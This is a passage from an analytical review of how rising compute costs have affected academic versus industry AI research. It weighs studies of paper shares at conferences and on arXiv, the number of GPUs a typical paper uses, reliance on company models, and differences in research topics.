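| Settle for minor technical questions | Impact, and possibly promotion |
| Try large-scale work anyway | Most of the budget, on an experiment that may fail |
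| Study toy problems | Publicity and perhaps funding; some fields, such as language, are hard to scale down |
| Adapt released models | Problems too different from what the models learned |
| Analyse released models | A direct contribution to new capabilities |
| Use reinforcement learning to avoid large datasets | Often little or no saving in compute, because trial and error is expensive |
| Build small models | Abilities that need a larger model |
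| Work in an established niche | Easy access to the main conferences, and influence outside the niche |
| Choose a problem few people care about | Company, and any assurance that the problem will matter |
| Try things that shouldn't work | A steady supply of successful results |
| Do research that would embarrass a company | Little, for someone with tenure or no job to lose |
| Start a company | Academic security, and time for research without a product |
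| Work with a company, or join one | Some freedom to publish |

The two professors' list of options is unranked advice, not data on what academics do. Both have tenure and work mainly on AI for games, a niche that few large companies take seriously. A doctoral student would find it harder to spend five years on a problem that nobody else cares about. The same shortage of compute may therefore lead a senior professor to take more risks and a student to take fewer.

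### Why large models can also be cheap to study

Academics can still study large models without training them, because anyone can download the trained parameters of open-weight models. Training requires six FLOP per parameter per token, of which about two go to making predictions and four to working out how to adjust the parameters. Running a trained model requires only the two for predictions. Our eight-GPU server, which would need decades to train a 70-billion-parameter model, could thus use one to process 100,000 passages of 1,000 tokens in a little over an hour, if it kept up the same speed. Writing new text would take longer because it uses the chips less efficiently.

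Adapting a model can also be cheap. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which one consumer GPU took about seven minutes to adapt RoBERTa, an existing language model, to a task with about 400,000 training sentences. The rising cost of training could therefore encourage academics to study the large models that companies release instead of building their own. BERT, which Google released in 2018, became so popular with researchers that studying it became known as "BERTology".

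Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models do not release the training data and often disclose little about it beyond the number of tokens. This makes it difficult to study how a downloaded model acquired an ability or a bias. Apertus avoids the problem because its developers also published its training code, data preparation scripts and intermediate versions, but few models of its size are this open.

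Academics who rely on company models also have to work with whatever companies choose to release. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that a release can steer outside research toward topics that interest the company. Academics may find those topics worthwhile, but they have less say in which models exist.

### Three predictions

The arguments so far support three different predictions about academics:

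- **Retreat:** they leave research on large models for topics that need less compute.
- **Dependence:** they continue to study large models but build on those that companies train.
- **Convergence:** they adopt the same research agenda as companies.

Dependence on industry and convergence with its goals can occur separately. A historian who adapts a company's model to read medieval Latin depends on industry but has different goals. A university team might share industry's goals and compete with companies on the same benchmarks, using a model it trained itself on a national supercomputer. All three trends could also occur at once in different parts of the field.

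| Measure over time | Retreat | Dependence | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of academics' own papers about large models | Falls | Stays level or rises | Moves toward industry's share |
| Origin of the large models they use | Not decisive | Increasingly companies | Not decisive |
| Overlap with the topics of industry papers | Probably falls | Could go either way | Rises |

The variety of topics can help too. Houssard measures it with Shannon entropy:

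H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i. If every paper is about the same topic, H is zero. If ten topics are equally common, H is about 2.3 with natural logarithms. A fall in academic entropy toward industry's level would fit convergence, but it would not be enough by itself, since two groups can have equally varied interests with no topic in common.

In Houssard's sample of about 9,300 papers with public code, academic-only papers covered more varied topics than industry papers, while papers by mixed teams resembled industry papers. This suggests that academic research has not completely converged with industry research. However, the study did not follow the same researchers over time, and academics may have chosen to work with companies whose interests they already shared.

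Tracking individuals would also help show whether academics are changing topics or leaving. If large-model researchers leave universities for companies, the average academic topic will change even if nobody who stays has changed their work. Measuring compute directly would be better than inferring it from an author's employer. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. They found no strong correlation between compute and whether the research took place in academia or industry.

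Even if academics have clearly retreated from scaling, cost might have little to do with it. *Video Understanding* (2026) says the compute gap has left some academics uninterested in scaling, but notes that others consider the benefits of scale obvious and prefer more fundamental questions. To separate these explanations, one could compare researchers who suddenly gain access to a large machine with similar researchers who do not. If cost was holding them back, those with the new machine should start training larger models. If they continue with the same topics, the reason is more likely to be preference, career incentives or a lack of engineers.

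## Have universities lost ground in published papers?

Universities still write most AI papers, although companies now build nearly all the largest models. But from 2012 to 2019, universities ranked 201st to 500th in the world published fewer papers at the leading AI conferences than trends elsewhere in computer science predicted. The top 50 universities and the big technology companies published many more. It is harder to show that compute caused these differences.

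### Comparing AI with the rest of computer science

The main evidence on lower-ranked universities comes from Ahmed and Wahed, who treated the 2012 ImageNet result as a natural experiment. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences held between 2000 and 2019. Ten were AI conferences, including NeurIPS and the main conferences on computer vision and language processing. The other 47 covered fields such as cryptography, databases and operating systems.

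For each conference and year, the researchers counted the papers with at least one author from a particular group, such as universities ranked 201 to 300 in the QS World University Rankings. They then estimated how many papers the group would have published without the rise of deep learning.

The simplest method is to compare the change at AI conferences with the change at other conferences. However, this only works if the two would otherwise have followed parallel trends, which Ahmed and Wahed could not confirm. They instead used the generalized synthetic control method, which gives a separate prediction for each AI conference. They first looked for patterns over time in the non-AI conferences, such as a slow rise in company research that affects some conferences more than others. They then used the years before 2012 to measure how closely each AI conference followed each pattern, and predicted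 the later years by assuming that these relationships would have continued.

The equation is

Yᵢₜ = δᵢₜθᵢₜ + βxᵢₜ + λᵢfₜ + αᵢ + ηₜ + εᵢₜ

Yᵢₜ is the group's number of papers at conference i in year t, and xᵢₜ is the total number of papers at that conference. fₜ stands for the shared patterns, and λᵢ is how strongly conference i follows them. αᵢ covers lasting differences between conferences, ηₜ covers changes that affect every conference in a given year, and εᵢₜ is random variation. δᵢₜ equals 1 for AI conferences from 2012 onward and 0 otherwise, so θᵢₜ is the effect of the deep learning boom.

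If a group published 100 papers at an AI conference and the rest of the equation predicts 60, the effect is 40 papers. Ahmed and Wahed report the average effect across the ten AI conferences from 2012 to 2019.

### Who gained and who fell behind

The 46 technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 published about 44 more papers per conference per year than predicted. Their gain grew over time and reached about 180 papers per conference in 2019. Large companies outside technology had no measurable gain. For all companies together, the gain was about 47 papers, but it dropped to 20 when Ahmed and Wahed left out the ten largest technology firms.

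The effect on universities depended on their rank. The table gives the main estimates and three checks, all in papers per conference per year. One check uses the QS ranking from 2011, because success in AI might have improved a university's later rank. Another uses the US News ranking. The third, in the last column, divides credit for each paper among its authors.

| University rank | Main estimate (QS 2018) | QS 2011 | US News 2018 | Credit divided among authors |
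|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | +40.2 | +36.9 | +19.0 | +18.3 |
| 51–100 | +4.2* | −6.1* | +6.4 | −6.1 |
| 101–200 | −0.1* | −5.1* | −7.1* | −6.2 |
| 201–300 | −14.3 | −13.9 | −14.9 | −11.9 |
| 301–500 | −5.6 | −6.4 | −4.2* | −7.1 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5% level.

Universities ranked 201 to 300 have the most consistent loss, at 12 to 15 papers in every column. One passage of the paper gives the loss as 8, which doesn't match these tables. The top 50 gained in every version, but the size of their gain is much less certain. It is about half as large with either a different ranking or credit shared among co-authors.

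"Fewer" here means fewer than predicted for a conference of that size. AI conferences were growing fast, so universities ranked 201 to 300 lost share but did not necessarily publish fewer papers than before. In the main estimate, these universities gain about 13 papers for every 100 added to a conference. If a conference grew by 500 papers, they could expect about 63 of them, so a shortfall of 14 would still leave them with about 49 more papers than they started with.

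The losses are also hard to express as percentages. Ahmed and Wahed put the loss for universities ranked 301 to 500 at about 25%, measured against these universities' average of 22 papers per conference. But that average covers all 57 conferences since 2000, and some AI conferences became far larger than the rest. NeurIPS had more than 2,300 papers by 2021, while the average conference in the sample had 189. The percentage loss at AI conferences was therefore probably smaller than 25%.

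How papers are counted matters even more for universities in the middle of the ranking. In the main estimate, a paper counts once for every group with an author on it. Suppose a paper has two authors, one who works at both New York University and Facebook, as the deep learning researcher Yann LeCun did at the time, and one who works at Google. The paper counts in full for both the technology firms and New York University's group. If credit is divided instead, the firms get three quarters of the paper and the university gets one quarter.

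On that basis, every group below the top 50 lost ground. The last column adds up to a net loss of about 13 papers per conference per year for the top 500 universities, while companies gained 26. The sum is rough because Ahmed and Wahed estimated each group separately. Still, it suggests that companies gained at the expense of universities as a whole, which the main estimates do not show.

However, companies published about 41 more papers per conference per year with universities and only 8 more on their own. About 26 of the additional joint papers involved a top-50 university, and about 4 involved a university ranked 301 to 500. So academics at leading universities had a much better chance of working with a company, and perhaps of using its chips. Because the lowest-ranked group also gained joint papers, its overall loss must have come from papers written without a company.

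Some institutions published few AI papers to begin with. Ahmed and Wahed found that 55 historically Black colleges and universities in the United States together published 260 papers at the AI conferences in 20 years. Another 278 colleges and universities that serve many Hispanic students published 2,913. Microsoft alone published 3,302, more than both groups combined. The 2012 result had no measurable effect on the historically Black institutions, possibly because they had published so little in AI before it.

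### Was compute the cause?

Ahmed and Wahed checked their method with placebo tests, in which it should find no effect. They applied it to two software engineering conferences and found no jump in papers from large technology firms after 2012. They also moved the assumed date of the shock from 2012 to 2009 and found no effect in the three years before 2012. This makes it likely that something specific to AI changed around 2012. However, these tests concern technology firms and do not directly check the losses of lower-ranked universities.

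Factors other than compute could explain the change. After 2012, companies had good reason to expect deep learning to make money, so they bought start-ups and hired AI professors. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. When a professor moves to a company, the company gains papers and the university loses them, even if both have plenty of GPUs. Prestige could also have shifted papers toward the most famous universities. If thousands more students want to study AI, the most famous departments can choose the strongest applicants, who go on to write papers.

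Ahmed and Wahed agree that talent and private datasets matter alongside compute. But all three became more important at about the same time, so a before-and-after comparison around 2012 can't separate their effects.

The comparison group may also bias the estimates. It includes conferences on robotics and information retrieval, which also took up deep learning. If companies became more active there for the same reason, the estimates are too low. But companies may also have moved researchers from other fields into AI, which would lower their numbers at the comparison conferences and make the estimates too high. Companies' share of papers at most non-AI conferences stayed fairly stable, so such moves are unlikely to explain much of the gain.

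Ahmed and Wahed tried to link these changes to compute, using OpenAI's yearly estimates of the compute used to train the best-known models. After 2012, an increase of one standard deviation in this figure was associated with about 29 more papers per conference for companies and 4 more for top-50 universities. For universities ranked 101 to 500, it was associated with fewer papers.

This is weak evidence because there is only one compute figure per year, and it is the same for Google as for a small university. That figure rose steeply during the 2010s, so anything else that rose steeply in those years, such as salaries for AI researchers, could produce much the same result.

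Ahmed and Wahed also compared the words that different groups used in abstracts at AAAI, a general AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. They scored each word by how often it appeared in an abstract, multiplied by

log(number of abstracts / number of abstracts that contain the word)

so that words found almost everywhere counted for little. Large technology firms scored highest on deep learning terms. Universities ranked 301 to 500 scored higher on older methods and on terms such as "computational cost". That is what one would expect if they were short of compute, but a department might also keep to older methods because nobody there has trained in deep learning.

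The study gives fairly convincing evidence that a gap opened at AI conferences after 2012. Its evidence that compute caused the gap is much less convincing, and it does not measure how many GPUs any university had.

### Industry's share since 2020

The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. It has since fallen at several of the main conferences.

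*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among papers that reported experiments or other data, the share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably. The model identified affiliations correctly in about 96% of the 160 papers the researchers checked by hand.

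*Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2025) found a similar reversal with a different method. It extracted affiliations from 20,549 papers at AAAI and IJCAI, another general AI conference. Joint papers by companies and universities became more common from 2018, peaked around 2020 or 2021 and then became less common. The two studies are not fully independent, since both include papers from AAAI and IJCAI.

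A lower share does not necessarily mean fewer company papers. The five conferences in Coakley and colleagues' study published 5,921 papers in 2020 and 12,026 in 2024, so industry's share would have had to fall by about half before its number of papers fell. A lower share also does not necessarily mean that academics have caught up. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products. If so, universities are gaining share partly because companies are publishing less of their research.

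In language processing, industry's share of papers has stayed high. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers. The share with an industry author was below 25% from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still more than a third in 2024. Language processing also has the most obvious need for large models, so this pattern fits the compute argument better than the overall decline does.

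Even there, just 2.7% of the papers had only industry authors. At EMNLP, one of the field's top conferences, 35% of papers had an industry author, compared with 18% at workshops. Studies that cover only the top conferences therefore overstate how dominant companies are in the field as a whole.

### Academic papers on arXiv

Papers compete for places at conferences, so a university can lose share at NeurIPS while its researchers write more papers than ever. This is another reason to look beyond conferences. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) studied about 127,000 papers in the AI category of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review. They used a language model to sort the papers by the authors' affiliations. The percentages below are shares of the papers they could classify.

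| Type of paper | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Academic-only | 5,241 (62%) | 18,335 (65%) |
| Mixed | 2,528 (30%) | 7,441 (26%) |
| Industry-only | 729 (9%) | 2,594 (9%) |
| Unclassified | 4,021 | 16,462 |

The number of academic-only papers increased 3.5-fold in four years, and about 91% of the classified papers had at least one academic author in both 2021 and 2025. These figures show no sign that academics have stopped publishing on AI.

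The small rise in the academic-only share may not be real. Maganur and Kejriwal could not classify 32% of the papers in 2021 or 37% in 2025. They checked 50 of these from each year by hand and assigned the rest in the same proportions. With this correction, academic-only papers made up about 64% of the total in both years, and mixed papers 27% in 2021 and 28% in 2025.

In 2025, 62% of a sample of just 50 papers, representing more than 16,000, were academic-only. With so few papers sampled, the true figure could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. This uncertainty alone means that the overall academic-only share could be anywhere from about 59% to 69%. The data can rule out a collapse in academic publishing, but not a shift of a few points.

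### Do academics and companies work together less than expected?

Maganur and Kejriwal also asked whether mixed papers are as common as they would be if authors formed teams at random. Their Normalized Collaboration Index is

NCI = actual share of mixed papers / share expected from random teams

A value of 1 means that academics and company researchers write together as often as chance would predict. If every author belongs to one sector or the other, the chance that a random team of k people includes both is

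P(mixed) = 1 − p_Aᵏ − p_Iᵏ

where p_A and p_I are the shares of academic and industry authors. The paper's figures on team size imply that about 72% of authors are academics and 28% work in industry. For a team of five, this gives

1 − 0.72⁵ − 0.28⁵ ≈ 0.80

So about 80% of five-author papers should be mixed. But only about 19% of all papers in the dataset were labelled mixed, which gives an index of roughly 0.19 / 0.80 ≈ 0.24. The published monthly values, which use the actual team sizes, are mostly between 0.23 and 0.37.

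Maganur and Kejriwal see this as evidence of an institutional divide and name the compute divide as a likely cause. But random mixing is a very demanding baseline. Under it, only 19% of five-person teams would come entirely from universities, although a professor and four students is a very ordinary team. People mostly write papers with those they work with, so the index would probably be well below 1 in almost any field, including those that need no expensive equipment.

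Two choices in the calculation also push the index down. First, unclassified papers count toward the total but never as mixed. When Maganur and Kejriwal reassigned these papers, the index's typical values rose to between 0.33 and 0.47. Second, they assumed that half of each mixed paper's authors work in industry. If the true share is a quarter, the expected figure for a team of five falls from 80% to about 67%.

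Changes in the index would be more informative than its level. It should have fallen between 2021 and 2025 if rising costs were driving the sectors apart, or risen if academics were relying more on companies for compute. It showed no clear trend in machine learning or language processing, but rose slightly in human-computer interaction, a field that doesn't need especially large amounts of compute.

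### Language models in software engineering

Software engineering is a useful comparison because its researchers can choose whether to work with language models. Williams, Kyrkos and colleagues (2026), in *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research*, analysed 1,918 papers from ICSE, the field's leading conference. ICSE was also one of the two conferences in Ahmed and Wahed's placebo test, where the 2012 result had no visible effect on technology firms.

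In the main research track from 2023 to 2026, academic-only papers made up 63.4% of papers based on language models and 70.9% of the rest. Companies took part in 23.4% of the language model papers and 16.9% of the others. These differences are modest, but with about 1,000 papers they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Industry's overall involvement in the conference hardly changed, however. It was 20.5% from 2019 to 2022 and about 19% from 2023 to 2026. Companies' work there did become more concentrated on language models.

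Language model papers are similarly concentrated in a few universities and other institutions. Of the 165 American institutions that published at ICSE from 2023 to 2026, 85 took part in language model research, and seven of them appeared on more than half of the country's language model papers. In China, five of 82 institutions did the same. Some of this concentration would occur anyway, because there were fewer language model papers for institutions to appear on. Comparing equal numbers of papers from each group would be more convincing.

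In 2026, 121 institutions published at ICSE for the first time since at least 2018, and 64 of them, including 34 academic institutions, worked on language models. About 81% of the language model papers involving a newcomer used a commercial model, compared with 67.5% of language model papers from 2023 to 2025. Paying for access to a company's model may make it easier for new groups to enter the field, since they don't need their own GPUs. This is a guess, because Williams and colleagues did not measure what any of the research cost.

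### Which universities lost ground

Universities ranked 201 to 500 lost ground most clearly, publishing fewer papers at leading AI conferences between 2012 and 2019 than they could have expected. Universities ranked 51 to 200 also lost ground if credit for each paper is divided among its co-authors, but not clearly otherwise. The top 50 gained by either method. On arXiv, academics as a whole have roughly held their share of papers since 2021.

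It is not clear whether the gap among universities has continued to widen. Coakley and colleagues and Maganur and Kejriwal both treat academia as a single group, so a stable total could hide further losses at lower-ranked universities. Repeating Ahmed and Wahed's analysis with papers from the 2020s would help, although comparison conferences that deep learning has not affected would be hard to find.

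Paper counts are also becoming a worse measure of research. Maganur and Kejriwal cite estimates that language models helped prepare more than 10% of recent papers in some venues. If AI makes papers quicker to write, a group can publish more without doing more research, and the groups that use it most will appear to gain ground. Limits on how many papers each person may submit can have the opposite effect, lowering a prolific lab's count even if it does as much research as before.

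## Have academics moved to smaller, theory-led or method-led work?

Academics still study large models and lead most of the papers about them. The typical paper uses a few GPUs and a model that a company trained. During the 2010s, academics lost share in compute-heavy fields, but their papers increasingly mentioned compute. It is unknown whether they have also turned to theory, because the studies that compare academic and company research do not count theory papers.

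### The academic share of compute-heavy fields

Besiroglu and colleagues found the clearest sign of a retreat. They used OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, to examine about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. They compared how often a subfield's abstracts used compute-related words with the share of its papers that came from academic-only teams. A 10% rise in the frequency of these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share. The fall was larger in language subfields, at 2.18% in machine translation, 2.43% in natural language processing and 2.76% in language modelling.

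These effects are small. If academic-only teams wrote 70% of the papers in a subfield, a 1.73% fall would lower their share to 68.8%. If the same relationship held for larger changes, a doubling of compute-related words would lower it to about 62%.

Academics' share can fall without academics leaving, if companies publish more. Compute-related words became 17.8% more common in academic abstracts over the period and 33.0% more common in industry abstracts. If academics had retreated from compute-heavy research altogether, these words should have become rarer in their abstracts. The difference between the sectors was especially large in robotics, reinforcement learning, language processing and transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for another.

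All of this depends on how well the words measure compute. Besiroglu and colleagues made a word cloud of the most common words in the abstracts of papers that presented models trained with at least 10¹⁹ FLOP, then picked the ones they expected to be associated with large-scale computing. Some of the 42 terms are specific, such as "GPU" and "distributed computing", but others are ordinary words such as "size", "days", "months" and "engineering".

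Two problems with the list bias the results in opposite directions. It includes "memory", "latency" and "budget", and a paper about running a model on a cheap phone might well use all three. Academics who turned to such work because they lacked GPUs would therefore seem to be doing more compute-heavy research, when they had moved away from it. The list also includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "Gshard", which are names of company systems, and "175B" and "530B", which are the sizes of company models. Companies built most of the largest models, so the list partly captures how companies write, which would make the link between compute words and company authors look stronger than it is.

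The threshold of 10¹⁹ FLOP was also fairly low by the end of the period. One modern GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, the speed assumed earlier for the eight-GPU server, would reach it in about seven hours.

Besiroglu and colleagues tried other reasonable choices of words and still found a strong negative link, particularly in language processing. However, a word in an abstract may describe a paper's subject rather than the computing it used.

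### How much hardware a typical paper uses

The hardware that researchers report is a more direct measure. Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers accepted between 2022 and 2024 at eight conferences on machine learning and language. They searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model" and found 5,889 papers on foundation models. For comparison, they added 751 papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR, one of the eight conferences. After they removed 123 duplicates, 6,517 accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers remained.

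They then used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to extract details such as the number and type of GPUs from each paper. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, because many papers leave these details out.

The median accepted paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used far more. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and this hardly changed over the three years. Reviewers' preferences don't seem to explain the low numbers, since the rejected ICLR papers used slightly fewer GPUs on average and had a very similar distribution. The surveyed projects were also small and short, with a median of four contributors and an average length of about five months.

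Four GPUs is small-scale by current standards, but it isn't obviously fewer than researchers used before. The Toronto team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had two GPUs, and according to MacKenzie, a typical project in the next couple of years used at most eight. Companies have since gone from using a few chips to hundreds of thousands. Many academics may therefore have stayed at a small scale rather than moved to one.

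Counting chips misses some of the growth in computing. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* found that the computing reported in papers from 22 conferences, measured in hours on one type of chip, rose significantly between 2020 and 2025. Both results can be right, because a team can keep the same number of GPUs but replace them with faster ones or run them for longer.

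### Why academics and companies look so similar

Hao and colleagues found no significant difference in GPU numbers between academic and industry papers. Only papers on pre-training differed significantly, with more GPUs than papers on later stages. This result and the fivefold gap in hardware at NeurIPS 2021 measure different things, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

The fivefold gap is a difference between averages, whereas the Mann-Whitney test that Hao and colleagues report compares ranks. It roughly measures whether a random paper from one group is likely to use more GPUs than a random paper from the other. Suppose 95 of 100 company papers use four GPUs each and the other five use 1,000 each. The average is about 54, but the median is still four, and the five large projects would barely affect a test based on ranks. Ordinary company papers can therefore resemble ordinary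 academic papers even if companies do nearly all the very large projects. When Hao and colleagues measured processing power instead of the number of GPUs, industry did dominate the top of the range.

They also assigned each paper to the senior author's first-listed institution, so a paper from a project that a professor led on a company's cluster counts as academic. Counting GPUs leaves out other chips, including the TPUs that Google designed and uses for much of its own research. Google and Microsoft published the most papers in the dataset.

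Missing data is a bigger problem. The automated search found a GPU count in only 16.5% of papers, partly because the software missed some. Two researchers read the 312 surveyed papers and found a GPU count in 172, while GPT-4o mini found one in only 116. If it missed a third of the counts everywhere, about a quarter of all papers gave one. Nobody knows whether the rest used similar hardware. Besiroglu and colleagues found that industry-only teams were less likely to release their code, so companies may also be less willing to describe their largest machines.

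Even when a paper states how many GPUs were used, the number can be too low. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the author's own answer for 140 papers. The author reported more GPUs than the paper in 65 cases and fewer in 21. Some respondents explained that they had left experiments out of the final paper. The survey provides little evidence about companies, however, because the researchers recruited through university mailing lists and social media, and 267 of the responses came from academic first authors, compared with 36 from industry.

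The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore decent evidence about typical projects but poor evidence about the largest ones. It suggests that small-scale work is normal in both sectors, so using four GPUs for a project is not by itself a sign that an academic has moved to smaller work.

### The growth of research on language models

Academics seem to have devoted a growing share of their papers to large models, which suggests that cost has not driven them away.

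*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) assigned topic labels to 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. At ACL, a top conference on language processing, the label "large language models" applied to five papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025. ACL nearly tripled in size over those years, so the label's share of papers rose by a smaller factor, from 0.3% to 9.8%.

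Some of this growth reflects a change in vocabulary. Researchers had long studied language models under other names, and the label "pre-trained language models" peaked at ACL in 2021 before the newer term replaced it. The broader phrase "language model" gives a fairer comparison. Across all five conferences, it was among the keywords of fewer than 340 papers a year up to 2022 and of 3,720 papers in 2025. Its share of all papers rose from at most 4% to about 19%, which is a large increase but much smaller than 90-fold.

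Khanbayov and Kurban do not separate academics from companies, but academics must have contributed to many of these papers. Bosten and Kleinberg found that only 2.7% of language processing papers had only industry authors. At that rate, ACL would have had about 120 such papers in 2025. Even if all of them carried the label, more than 300 of the 447 would have had an author from outside industry. But more than a third of papers in the field have at least one industry author, so this calculation can't show how many academics worked without a company partner.

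The data from Hao and colleagues do separate the sectors, by senior author. Academics led 4,851 of the foundation-model papers, companies led 1,425 and other organisations led 239. Academics therefore led about three quarters. In 2024, foundation-model papers made up 34.6% of all papers accepted at the eight conferences. If academics led three quarters of those as well, then academic-led papers on foundation models were about

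0.346 × 0.745 ≈ 26%

of everything accepted that year. Academics can't have led more than 100% of the accepted papers, so at least 26% of academic-led papers were about foundation models.

For 2022, the same method gives a share of at most 4%, assuming that academics led at least half of all papers. This looks too low, because the dataset contains no foundation-model papers from ICLR or ICML that year, although the two conferences together accepted more than 2,300 papers. The 26% share for 2024 is therefore more reliable than the estimated increase from 2022.

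An earlier arXiv dataset also points to rapid growth in language model research. *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) covers 16,979 papers on language models posted between January 2018 and September 2023. Such papers rose from 29% of arXiv's language category before 2023 to 55% in 2023. They had reached 12% of all computer science and statistics papers by mid-2023.

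Academics wrote a growing share of these papers. There were 2.3 academic papers for every industry paper before 2023 and 3.3 in 2023, counting joint papers on both sides. The combined share from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta fell from 19.3% to 13.0%. Part of the shift may come from companies publishing less of their research, as with the conference papers discussed earlier. Even so, academics' growing share is hard to reconcile with the idea that they abandoned the subject as it became more expensive.

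In 2023, about half of the first authors and 39% of the last authors, who are usually the senior ones, had never posted a language processing paper on arXiv before. Newcomers with earlier papers in other areas, such as computer vision, software engineering and security, often applied language models to problems in their own field. Movva and colleagues don't report how many newcomers were academics, but many probably were, because universities produced most of the papers.

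Reinforcement learning needs so much computing that it is a useful test of whether researchers have moved to smaller work. At the five conferences in Khanbayov and Kurban's data, the number of papers on it rose from about 138 in 2017 (5.6% of all papers) to 1,202 in 2025 (6.1%). The figures combine academia and industry, but they show no general move away from this compute-heavy topic.

### Working with models that companies train

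Academics can take part in this research cheaply because most of it starts with an existing model. Hao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to sort papers by the stage they covered. About 48.7% were on inference (running a trained model), 36.1% on post-training and 13.3% on pre-training. Papers on inference increased the most over the three years.

These shares combine academic and industry papers, but pre-training papers can make up at most about 18% of the academic-led ones. About 870 of the 6,517 papers were about pre-training, and academics led 4,851 papers in total, so the share would reach 18% only if academics had led all 870. The true share is probably lower, since companies do a lot of pre-training research.

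The sorting is rough because GPT-4o mini used titles and abstracts and had to assign each paper to one stage. A paper on pre-training might also describe a tiny model that one GPU can train in an afternoon. Still, most academic-led papers on foundation models were sorted into stages after pre-training, and errors would have to be very common to change that result.

The models in these papers came mainly from companies. Researchers most often used Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and OpenAI's GPT models were also common.

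This reliance on company models began before ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues searched every NeurIPS paper from 2018 to 2022 for mentions of Google's BERT and two of its variants. They counted papers that studied the model, for example by modifying its design or testing how its performance changed with different inputs, but not those that used it only as a point of comparison. The count rose more than threefold between 2019 and 2021, to 65 papers, or about 3% of the conference. NeurIPS grew by around 60% over the same two years, so the share of papers on BERT roughly doubled.

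Besiroglu and colleagues present this as part of an academic shift toward industry's open models, but they did not split the count by affiliation, so a paper by Google researchers on their own model would count the same as one from a university group. Language papers are also a minority at NeurIPS. Reliance on BERT was far more widespread within language processing, where nearly half of recent papers cited it, according to a finding cited by Movva and colleagues.

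Academics also have to adjust when companies change what they release. Papers on BERT and on embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words, became a smaller share of language model research in 2023. Many of those papers had examined how a model represents information internally. Movva and colleagues suggest that such work may have become less common because outsiders can no longer see the internal calculations of the most widely used models, such as GPT-4. Having more GPUs wouldn't solve that problem, so compute isn't the only limit on what academics can do with a company's model.

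### What academics study that companies do not

Academics and companies can ask different questions about the same models. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) compared the topics of AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020. They used software to identify 750 topics by grouping words that tend to occur in the same abstracts, then dropped 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

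Company papers were more likely than those from other institutions to cover language, computer vision, search and recommendation, advertising, and efficient GPU use. Academic papers more often covered medical imaging, healthcare, epidemics, and the ethics and law of AI. Companies also did relatively little work on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic, or on statistical methods outside deep learning.

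Companies covered a narrower range of topics overall. Klinger and colleagues measured variety in three ways. One of them, the Rao-Stirling index, takes account of how different the topics are:

D = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. If two topics each account for half of all papers, a distance of 0.8 between them gives an index of 0.4, and a distance of 0.2 gives an index of 0.1. So an organisation that publishes on two closely related topics scores much lower than one that publishes on two distant topics.

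In repeated random samples of 1,000 papers from after 2015, papers with a company author were less varied on every measure. The difference is less certain for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues also compared 188 universities, companies and other institutions, adjusting for how much each published. On the two measures that account for how evenly papers are spread across topics, companies were narrower in all 12 versions of the analysis, but the gap was statistically significant at the 5% level in only three.

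MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the organisations with the least varied research, along with Google and Microsoft, although the margins of error were wide. All four universities are rich and have strong ties to industry. If a shortage of compute pushes academics toward unusual topics, it would make sense for the best-equipped universities to resemble companies most. But their researchers may also share companies' interests for other reasons, such as the jobs their students hope to get.

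Movva and colleagues found a similar division in later data on language models. Academics more often applied models to tasks outside language processing and studied the models' effects on society. Companies produced a disproportionate share of the most cited papers, including papers on new foundation models and on ways to make models more efficient. Joint papers tended to focus on the companies' topics.

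*Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* describes efficiency as an academic priority. Researchers who are short of GPUs have an obvious reason to look for ways to use fewer, but so do large companies, because one that serves millions of users saves a lot of money if each answer costs 10% less. Growth in efficiency research at universities would therefore not prove that a lack of compute is pushing academics toward smaller work.

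Besiroglu and colleagues found a clearer contrast in engineering when they compared leading language processing papers from industry and academia. The industry papers often dealt with splitting training across many chips, saving memory and keeping large runs stable, subjects mostly absent from the academic papers. The researchers describe the difference as stark but give no counts. It is unsurprising, since a group with only a few GPUs seldom faces the problems of running a large cluster.

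### Are academic norms converging on industry's?

Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* shows convergence mainly in teams that include both academics and company researchers. Purely academic papers covered a wider range of topics than mixed or industry papers.

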